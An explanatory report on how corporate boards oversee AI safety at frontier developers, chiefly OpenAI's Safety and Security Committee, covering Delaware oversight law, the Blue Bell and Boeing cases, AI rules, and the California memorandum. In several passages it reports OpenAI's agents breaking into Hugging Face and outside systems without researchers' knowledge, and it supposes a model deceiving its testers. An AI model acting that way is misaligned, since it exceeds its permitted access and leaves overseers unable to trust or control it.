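# Board oversight of AI safety at frontier developers: mandates, escalation and the record of directives

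## What a board is and how safety decisions reach it

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board, told a federal court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field 2026, The Verge). His testimony is sworn evidence that directors, and not only executives, have intervened in a leading AI company's releases. The public knows little more because Kolter treats the committee's proceedings as confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*) and because the judge had warned the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

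Board oversight of AI safety is a company's directors supervising the dangers of the AI systems it builds. The subject concerns a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors have the formal power to stop an unsafe release or order executives to repair a dangerous practice, but their actual power depends on what reaches them and whether anyone has to obey their decisions. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because several of its former directors testified under oath in the 2026 trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over its charitable mission.

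### What directors do, and what they leave to others

A board is the small group of directors who are legally responsible for a company. It appoints and can remove the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and supervises management (the chief executive and other executives who run the company day to day). In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, telling him only that he had not been consistently candid. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, testified that the directors rejected Elon Musk's bid to buy the organisation because they did not think one person should control the mission (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Supervision is less visible than these decisions, but safety depends on it most. Directors ask for reports, question the people who wrote them, and check later what changed. Delaware law makes part of this work a legal obligation, called the duty of oversight.

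Directors rely on what staff report to them and do not test models or manage engineers themselves. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. He said one team works on guardrails and evaluations, another on the company's published safety policy, another on helping to train models in line with human values, and another on the specification for how models should behave, while others carry out investigations. The SSC had four members when O'Brien profiled its chair in November 2025, too few to redo this work, so they have to judge how far to trust the reports they receive.

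Most of these directors also have other jobs. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and when he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) also listed advisory posts at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Adam D'Angelo, another member of the committee, was chief executive of the website Quora at the same time. There is a good reason to choose people with outside jobs, since a director who lives on a salary from the company is badly placed to dismiss the person who runs it. But part-time directors have less time for the company and know less about it, because they see it mostly through papers and meetings that management prepares.

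Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Neither witness is neutral, since Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But both accounts indicate that management did not consult the board before launching ChatGPT.

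OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the commercial company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board. Kolter has no seat on the commercial board, but he may attend its meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, also observes the commercial board without a vote, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

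### Board committees, management committees and advisory councils

Boards hand detailed work to committees of their own members, such as the SSC. A board committee acts with whatever part of the board's authority the full board has given it. A management committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of staff and works for the executives. The SAG reviews findings about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An advisory council is a panel, usually of outside experts, that a company asks for opinions.

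These bodies differ in what they can do when the chief executive disagrees with them. If the SAG recommends against a release, the executives it advises can still go ahead, and its members can only take the matter higher. Management can also proceed over an advisory council's objection. Only the board committee holds the board's own authority. If it has the power to forbid a release and does so, an executive who proceeds is defying the board, and the board can dismiss that executive.

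A body's name is a poor guide to what it is. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which figured in the trial, was an internal review body, not a board of directors. A committee of directors may also have less power than its title suggests. In August 2024 OpenAI described the SSC as responsible for "making recommendations", and its members included Altman and some of the company's technical experts. The committee kept its name, but by September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, Altman had left it and it could delay a release until the company dealt with its safety concerns.

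A committee's mandate sets out in writing what it may review, require and forbid, and its exact wording matters. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and he used the word "requested" again in court. People can ordinarily decline a request, but only the mandate determines whether management may decline this one.

### The terms of a safety decision

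A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. The levels are called capability thresholds, and they mark the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm unless the developer adds new protections. Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that paper, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks. It found conditions for halting a deployment in eight of them and conditions for halting development in seven. Ten had provisions on accountability, a category that includes mere intentions to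 set up oversight by a board or by outsiders.

Developers also publish a system card for a model. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a document that sets out the model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. Musk's company xAI calls its equivalents "model cards". The drawback for a director is that a system card covers testing staff have already done, and someone has usually decided to release the model by the time the public reads it.

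A critical deployment is a release or internal use of a model whose capabilities or safeguards make a serious failure possible. The term is broader than OpenAI's own label "critical", which its framework reserves for the highest level of concern. Releasing OpenAI's Astra model would have been a critical deployment in August 2026, when the company said "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, often before any public release. For example, OpenAI has AI models monitor other models during training and testing. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it involves no launch or waiting customers.

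Escalation is the passing of a decision or warning up to a body with more authority, as when an evaluator takes an alarming test result to the SAG, or the SAG takes it to the SSC. A directive is a formal order from the board or its committee to management, such as "Do not release this model until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards." Remediation means correcting the cause of a failure and showing that the correction works. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused training for two weeks and introduced controls that increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company denied that the controls were a direct reaction to that one incident. Introducing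 them would be only half of remediation, because someone would still have to show that they stop the behaviour.

### The path of a decision

A safety decision that works as intended passes through five steps.

1. Finding: a test result, an incident or a complaint tells someone in the company that a model or a practice may be dangerous.
2. Internal review: specialists such as the SAG check the finding against the safety framework and advise on safeguards.
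3. Management decision: executives release the model, restrict it, delay it or halt work on it.
4. Board review: the committee examines the decision. It does so beforehand if it has an approval right, a power under which the action may not go ahead without its consent.
5. Recorded outcome: the committee writes down what it decided and why, who must act and by when, and later how the matter ended.

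The early steps were visible in Astra's case in August 2026. OpenAI's internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so the company announced that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios said the framework required this, even without proof that the model had those capabilities. The later steps are harder to see. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, the company's head of safety systems explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article mentions no director or committee. The SSC may have reviewed or even prompted that decision, but an outsider reading the announcement would see a decision by management.

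The path can break at any of the five steps. At the first, the company may not notice a problem, in which case no committee can review it. According to Raj, OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Or an employee may notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of losing their job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had pressed Altman over fired safety researchers and asked him to protect whistleblowers. The appeal is evidence of the lawmakers' fears, but it does not establish why the researchers were fired.

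Internal review fails if a company releases a model without completing it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that one witness at the trial described how Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She thought the model itself posed no great risk, but she worried about the precedent, because a company that skips review for a harmless model has not shown that it will review a dangerous one. Musk's lawyer made the more serious charge that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. An expert witness on nonprofit governance said a board could not accept such conduct, but his answer assumed that the lawyer would prove the charge (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

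A review can also take place on time but use a framework that no longer covers the model's abilities, even if the model passes every test in it. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that the signals from its upcoming models called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

At the third step, executives who answer for revenue as well as safety may override their own reviewers, or make a defensible decision but tell too few people about it. KIOS's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers found further incidents with OpenAI's agents, which the researchers say the company knew about and kept quiet. They accuse OpenAI of keeping the incidents from the public, which leaves open what its directors had heard.

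Board review fails when a warning never reaches the board or reaches it in softened form, and the second failure is harder to see. In court, Musk's lawyer named two former directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, and two former executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not agree (Local News Matters, 2026). Directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them need another source of information, and part-time directors seldom have one unless someone has set it up in advance.

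Even a well-informed board may be unable to enforce its decisions. After the directors dismissed Altman in 2023, people started quitting the company, he had calls with board members about coming back, and he returned, according to his testimony as Field and Lopatto reported it. The dispute was about his candour, not the release of a particular model, so it is only indirect evidence about safety decisions. Still, a committee that orders an unpopular delay ultimately relies on the same power of dismissal.

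Keeping a record is the step a busy committee can most easily neglect. Suppose directors allow a release on condition that engineers repair a monitoring tool within a month. If nobody writes down the condition, who is responsible for it and when it is due, the deadline can pass unnoticed while the model stays in use and directors move on to other business. Without a record, outsiders also can't tell whether a committee intervenes or merely has the power to. When OpenAI made formal safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that they might prove "a really big deal" or might be just "the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

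## What the law requires of directors

Delaware law requires directors to set up a way of hearing about serious risks and to pay attention to what they hear. Directors who neglect this duty are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which shareholders can seldom show. Delaware law matters here because OpenAI's commercial company, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, though Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada. The leading cases all come from other industries, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

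### The duty and the two ways to breach it

The duty of oversight dates from *Caremark* (1996). A healthcare company had paid about $250 million over illegal payments for patient referrals, and shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. The judge, William Allen, wrote that a board must satisfy itself that the company's reporting system will bring it the right information in time. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, repeated that warning in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

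Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank paid $50 million because its employees had not complied with a law against money laundering. The directors won because they had set up procedures and received periodic reports, even though the procedures failed. The court described two ways to breach the duty:

- No reporting system: the directors "utterly failed" to put any system of reports or controls in place.
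- Ignored warnings: the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, so problems went unaddressed. Judges call the warnings red flags.

*Stone* also treated a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness, which matters because Delaware lets a company's charter shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that directors are disloyal in this sense only if they know they are neglecting their duties. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough, so a board that tries to oversee a risk but does it badly has usually met its legal obligation.

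In *Clovis* (2019), a drug developer's board received regular reports on the clinical trial of its most important drug. Shareholders alleged that these reports showed managers counting results that the trial's own rules excluded, and the court let their claim that the board had ignored warnings go ahead. In *McDonald's* (2023), a judge held that officers, the senior executives below the board, also owe a duty of oversight, generally within their own area of responsibility. The complaint accused the restaurant chain's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. By the same reasoning, an AI company's head of safety would have to make an honest effort to collect information about dangerous models and pass serious warnings to superiors. The court later dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors. In a passage that Zurn quotes, it said judges presume that directors and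 officers choose their response to a red flag loyally and in good faith.

### Blue Bell: a board that heard nothing

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and very little else. In early 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can be fatal, spread from its plants into its products. Three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed the shareholder's suit that followed, on the view that he was really complaining about how well the company's controls had worked. Strine and his colleagues reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* because, on the facts alleged, Blue Bell's board had no controls of its own. It lacked:

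- a committee responsible for food safety;
- a regular time, such as once a quarter, when the full board discussed food safety;
- a protocol that required management to send the board its important safety reports.

The minutes of board meetings supplied much of the evidence. They show that the directors received good news but not bad. Management learned of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. A laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014, yet the minutes of the board's meetings on 29 January and in February and March mention no discussion of them. In April the directors discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from an environmental regulator. In September an executive told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. That report was the only board-level discussion of food safety on record before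 the recall.

Strine inferred from the minutes' silence on listeria that management had not told the board about it, and that nobody expected management to. Such silence doesn't prove that nobody raised the subject, but at this stage of a case the court must draw every fair inference in the shareholder's favour, and the shareholder had obtained the company's records before suing. The directors pointed to the company's safety manuals, the audits it commissioned and the government's inspections, and said that management regularly briefed them on operations, but they cited no record of themselves discussing listeria.

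The court rejected these answers. Manuals and inspections showed that management was following some of the rules, but not that the board was monitoring safety. General discussion of operations was not enough either, because it happens at almost every board meeting and almost any board would pass. An AI company's directors could face the same problem. A published safety framework, a staff body like the SAG and a contract with outside testers are useful, but they do not show that the directors themselves receive the results.

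The board did little better once it knew about the contamination. It met two days after the first, limited recall and heard that regulators were involved, then left the response to management. A month later, as the company recalled more products, the board passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and staff. Strine contrasted this with the emergency meetings and constant updates one might expect when a company finds a deadly bacterium in its food.

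### Boeing: the same company with and without a safety committee

Shareholders have sued Boeing's directors over safety oversight twice, with opposite results. The first suit followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, the judge who also wrote the 2026 ruling, allowed it to proceed. She found, as the Supreme Court had in the Blue Bell case, that the complaint described a board with no committee responsible for safety, no regular discussion of it and no protocol for safety reports. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and management told the directors about safety only when it chose to. The claim that the directors ignored warnings also survived, because they had allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a reason to investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

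In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had seen only a partial record at an early stage of the case. That caution is fair for both Boeing's first case and Blue Bell's, because these rulings decided that the allegations deserved a hearing, not that they were true. The Boeing case settled before trial in November 2021 for a $237.5 million payment to the company and a set of reforms, as Zurn recounts. Boeing created an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of its board and a safety organisation that reported to it. It also promised at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

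Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had removed the plug's four bolts to repair faulty rivets nearby and had not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody carried out a quality inspection before Boeing delivered the aircraft. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

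This time the board could show how it had overseen safety. It discussed safety at every meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its members had backgrounds in fields such as engineering, aviation and safety. The committee received reports on known risks, recent incidents and their causes, and concerns employees had raised. Management aimed to tell the board or the committee about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the door plug incident and twice more in the following week, and some of its members then inspected the factory.

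With so much reporting, the shareholders couldn't claim that no system existed. They argued that the reports themselves were dozens of red flags, and spent 95 pages reciting them. Zurn rejected the argument for several reasons:

- Some reports described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce or late supplies, and not breaches of the law.
- Some did not tell the board enough. One mentioned that the aviation regulator had opened formal actions against Boeing, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what those actions were about.
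- Some described problems that management was already trying to fix. Workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and the 2023 report admitted that the company's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But it also described further training and research into the causes.
- Some had no connection with the accident. Reports of stray objects left inside aircraft were not warnings about missing bolts.

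She also rejected the claim that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely. Management had delayed production increases when problems arose, which suggested the targets were flexible. Setting them was an ordinary business decision.

The certification problem is the most troubling part of this. Directors had heard for at least two years about a compliance failure that was not improving, and the law required nothing more of them because management had a plan. After the accident, the regulator's audit alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. The rulings give boards a strong reason to build a reporting system, but a weaker reason to insist that the problems it reveals get solved. An AI safety committee that met monthly, read every evaluation and accepted every repair plan management offered would probably be protected from this kind of lawsuit, even if its company's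 models were unsafe.

### Would a court treat model safety the same way?

In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical", meaning that the business could not survive without it. As of early October 2026, no Delaware court is known to have decided whether model safety has the same status at an AI developer.

There is a good case that directors' duty of oversight covers model safety at frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little apart from access to their models, much as Blue Bell sold little apart from ice cream, and their own safety frameworks describe ways in which those models could contribute to severe harm. The comparison is looser for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, but Boeing also had other products, and airliner safety was still central to its business. If the directors of a frontier developer had no committee,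 no regular discussion and no required reports on model safety, a shareholder could make most of the same allegations as in the Blue Bell complaint.

A claim that directors ignored warnings would be harder to bring. Delaware judges distinguish the risk of breaking the law from ordinary business risk, and one noted that, as of 2022, no court there had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Zurn quotes that judge's ruling in *Bingle*, a case about hackers who had used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers. He wrote that, unless a statute or regulation says otherwise, how hard a company works to stop crimes by outsiders is a question of business risk. Misuse of AI models looks similar. If staff warned the board that criminals could use a new model to break into computer systems, and no law required particular safeguards, a court could well decide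 that releasing the model was a business judgment.

AI developers are mostly not subject to the kind of detailed safety regulations that govern food and aircraft makers. This is probably the weakest point in the analogy, though the analogy is getting stronger as governments write rules for AI. One plausible but untested argument is that where a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, a warning that staff are skipping the framework's tests is also a warning that the company is breaking the law.

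Shareholders would also have to connect the warning with the harm. Boeing's case suggests that courts will want a close match. A report that a model had deceived its testers might not count as a red flag for a biological attack, even if an engineer would see both as signs of weak control over the model. The connection is harder to show with new technology, because the first serious accident of a given kind may not closely resemble any earlier incident.

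The duty of oversight protects the company, not the public. A Blue Bell shareholder sued over the company's losses, including a cash shortage that forced it to accept an investment on poor terms. The duty gave no claim to the families of the people who died. If a model did great damage to outsiders but cost its developer nothing, shareholders would have no loss to recover.

People harmed by an AI system would more likely sue the developer for negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry some weight in such cases, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable and not just which ones were common. Its example is a 1932 case in which a court found fault with a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that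 was lost. On this reasoning, a developer could not defend weak safeguards just by showing that its competitors' were equally weak. A large damages award would also be a loss to the company, and its shareholders could then ask what the directors had known.

### Who can take directors to court

A suit over neglected oversight is normally a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Who has the right to sue depends on how the organisation is set up.

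| Organisation | Example | Who can sue | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Alphabet | A shareholder who already owned shares when the wrong occurred | Must usually show that the board cannot decide impartially whether to sue |
| Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group, Anthropic | The same shareholders for neglected oversight; larger ones for failing to weigh the public benefit | For the public-benefit claim, at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed |
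| Nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | Chiefly the state attorney general | The attorney general chooses whether to act |

Ordinary shareholders face this limit because the decision to sue belongs to the board, like other business decisions. A plaintiff has to show that at least half the directors could not decide fairly, for example because they would be suing themselves or a close friend. Blue Bell's shareholder initially fell one director short on a separate claim against two executives. He succeeded on appeal because another director, W.J. Rankin, owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on a question of governance, but Strine thought that suing someone was a much more serious step. Close ties between an AI company's directors and its founder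 could matter in the same way.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives the public less protection than its name suggests, because members of the public can't sue directors who neglect the stated benefit. At an unlisted company, shareholders can sue over this only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. If the company is worth $500 billion, that stake would cost $10 billion, so only very large investors could sue alone. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough of OpenAI Group to qualify, but many of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

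The Foundation has no shareholders. Delaware's attorney general can act because the Foundation is incorporated there, and California's because it holds charitable assets in the state. Unlike a shareholder, an attorney general does not have to show a financial loss to the company and can negotiate conditions before anything goes wrong, as both offices did with OpenAI in 2025. But enforcement depends on the priorities of an elected official with many other cases.

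Shareholders can also sue over what a company told them. Investors sued separately in federal court over the door plug, alleging securities violations. The judge declined to dismiss the case, and it was still pending when Zurn rejected the oversight claim. A developer that exaggerates its board's role in safety may therefore face more legal risk from the exaggeration than from the weak oversight itself.

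### Governance duties in rules written for AI

The most detailed guidance on boards comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause harm on a very large scale. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

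Under Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: overseeing how the company manages it, owning the risks and responding to serious incidents, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Giving the oversight role to a specific committee of the supervisory board, or to another suitable independent body, counts towards meeting the commitment. So does giving the support and monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not give the committee a veto over releases.

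California's SB 53 (2025) is binding but covers governance in much less detail. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices for ensuring that safety processes are carried out. The statute doesn't mention a board committee, so a company could comply by describing a committee of managers.

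If a company's framework says that directors review every critical deployment, skipping a review may break the law. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to describe the board's role as vaguely as the statute allows.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. A signatory that never appointed the committee would break its word, but the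 accord provides no way to make it comply.

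## Writing the committee's mandate

A board committee's power to stop a release comes from its mandate, which the company's own directors and lawyers usually write. Neither Delaware law nor the newer AI rules give a committee that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a good example because its mandate has taken three forms, and part of the latest is in a public agreement with California's Attorney General.

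A mandate can give a committee four kinds of authority, and a committee may hold several at once.

| Authority | What the committee may do | What management may do if it disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a course of action | Proceed, unless the full board adopts the advice | Easy to ignore |
| Delay | Postpone an action until management deals with a concern | Argue that it has dealt with the concern | Somebody has to judge when the delay ends |
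| Veto, or approval right | Withhold consent to an action | Change the plan and ask again | Covers only actions that management must bring to the committee |
| Orders | Require a particular repair, restriction or halt | Comply, or appeal to the full board if the mandate allows it | Directors must know enough to order the right thing |

A committee can issue an order at any time, whereas it can use a veto only when management asks for permission. For example, it could order management to add monitoring to a model that customers have been using for months.

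### From advice to orders in seventeen months

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, shortly after co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and Fortune (2024) suggested that his criticism might draw scrutiny to chief executive Sam Altman's place on the committee. According to OpenAI (2024), directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee, which also included five employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

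Altman therefore sat on both the committee that reviewed his company's safeguards and the board that received the committee's advice. A committee that includes the chief executive can't give the board an independent view of the chief executive's decisions, although executives have knowledge that outside directors lack and can put recommendations into effect quickly.

The 90-day review led OpenAI to restructure the committee, as *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced on 16 September. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would approve a new framework setting the conditions for a launch.

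Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now delay launches until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's wording was less clear, because it gave the committee oversight of launches "along with the full board". That could mean either body may delay a release, or that the committee needs the board's support. The difference matters when the chief executive has a vote on the full board but not on the committee.

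The third form came out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned its commercial arm into OpenAI Group PBC. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had investigated the plans for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He agreed not to object in return for commitments that OpenAI made to him in a signed memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments to that state.

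The agreements made the committee's powers harder to remove. A board can ordinarily change a committee's mandate by passing another resolution, but OpenAI and California can end their memorandum only if both agree in writing. A San Francisco court would decide any dispute about the memorandum.

### The California memorandum, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide "safety and security issues". They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the two, so they could weigh the danger of a release against the revenue lost by delaying it. The rule also covers the SSC's decisions, so the company's directors should not resist a halt on the grounds that it would cost investors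 money.

But the mission is broad enough to support opposite conclusions. A director could argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI releases a model quickly than if a less careful rival takes the lead. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the OpenAI Foundation's directors might favour speed because the Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years. The campaign also regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

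Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not of OpenAI Group. This protects its independence, but a committee of one corporation's board ordinarily has no legal power to give orders to another corporation. The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop a release. So the two organisations agreed to sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security.

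An approval right would be stronger than the delay power of 2024, but how much stronger depends on the word "effective", which the California Attorney General's memorandum does not define. It could mean that every major release needs the committee's formal consent, or that management may proceed unless the committee objects. Under the second reading, silence would count as consent, so the committee would have to notice a problem and object in time. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was.

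Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair must be a Foundation director and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. If he sat on the company's board, he could vote on budgets and strategy, which affect safety long before a release, but he would also owe duties to the company and could be removed by its shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors of OpenAI Group, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Shareholders have no such power over a chair who sits only on the Foundation's board.

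Paragraph 10 has a gap because the chair's right to information depends on what the company's board receives. If management doesn't tell that board about a failed test, the paragraph doesn't entitle the chair to hear about it. The paragraph also covers only the chair, and the other members may sit on both boards.

Paragraph 11 indicates that management may not refuse the SSC's delays, although Kolter described them in court as "requested". The SSC may "require mitigation measures", up to halting a model's release, even where the company's risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release". The alternative is a mandate that lets the committee act only when a model crosses a threshold in the safety framework. Engineers would find such a committee more predictable, but it would be powerless when the framework was out of date.

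The paragraph lets the SSC be stricter than the framework but leaves open whether the committee may approve a release that the framework forbids. It also mentions halting a release but not withdrawing a model already in use. Withdrawal could count as a mitigation measure, but a well-drafted mandate would specify whether the committee can require it.

Paragraph 11 also requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but it does not require consent or set a minimum notice period. For a change of control or of the company's mission, by contrast, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice, and the Attorney General can hire experts at its expense to review the plan. The duty to give notice of changes to the SSC's authority implies that the Foundation may make them, which is in some tension with OpenAI's promise in the same paragraph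 that the SSC "will continue to have" its authority.

In paragraph 12, OpenAI commits to keep reducing risks "to teens and others". The paragraph gives the SSC no role, but it raises the question of how much "safety" covers. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A committee that reviewed every feature affecting teenagers would have less time for catastrophic risks, so a mandate should state whether the committee or another body is responsible for harms to teenagers.

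Paragraph 13 obliges OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The clause is strong, but the support goes to the Foundation as a whole, which also makes grants, and the SSC has no known staff of its own. A mandate could instead give the committee a budget and let it hire its own experts. Otherwise the committee has to persuade the Foundation's board, most of whose directors also serve the company that would pay.

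### Does the power reach training and internal deployment?

The memorandum is least clear about the stages at which the SSC may intervene. Under paragraph 9, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right extends to company actions relating to safety and security "as described above". Training a model is part of developing it, so on a natural reading the SSC could forbid a training run or the use of a model by OpenAI's own staff. But paragraph 11 mentions only a halt to release, so a manager who wanted to keep the committee out of research could argue that its veto begins there. The broad reading fits the wording better, though no court is known to have ruled on it.

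OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were at the research stage, in a test of unreleased models, so there was no release to halt. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation, which suggests that the company accepts that research accidents are the committee's concern, at least after they happen.

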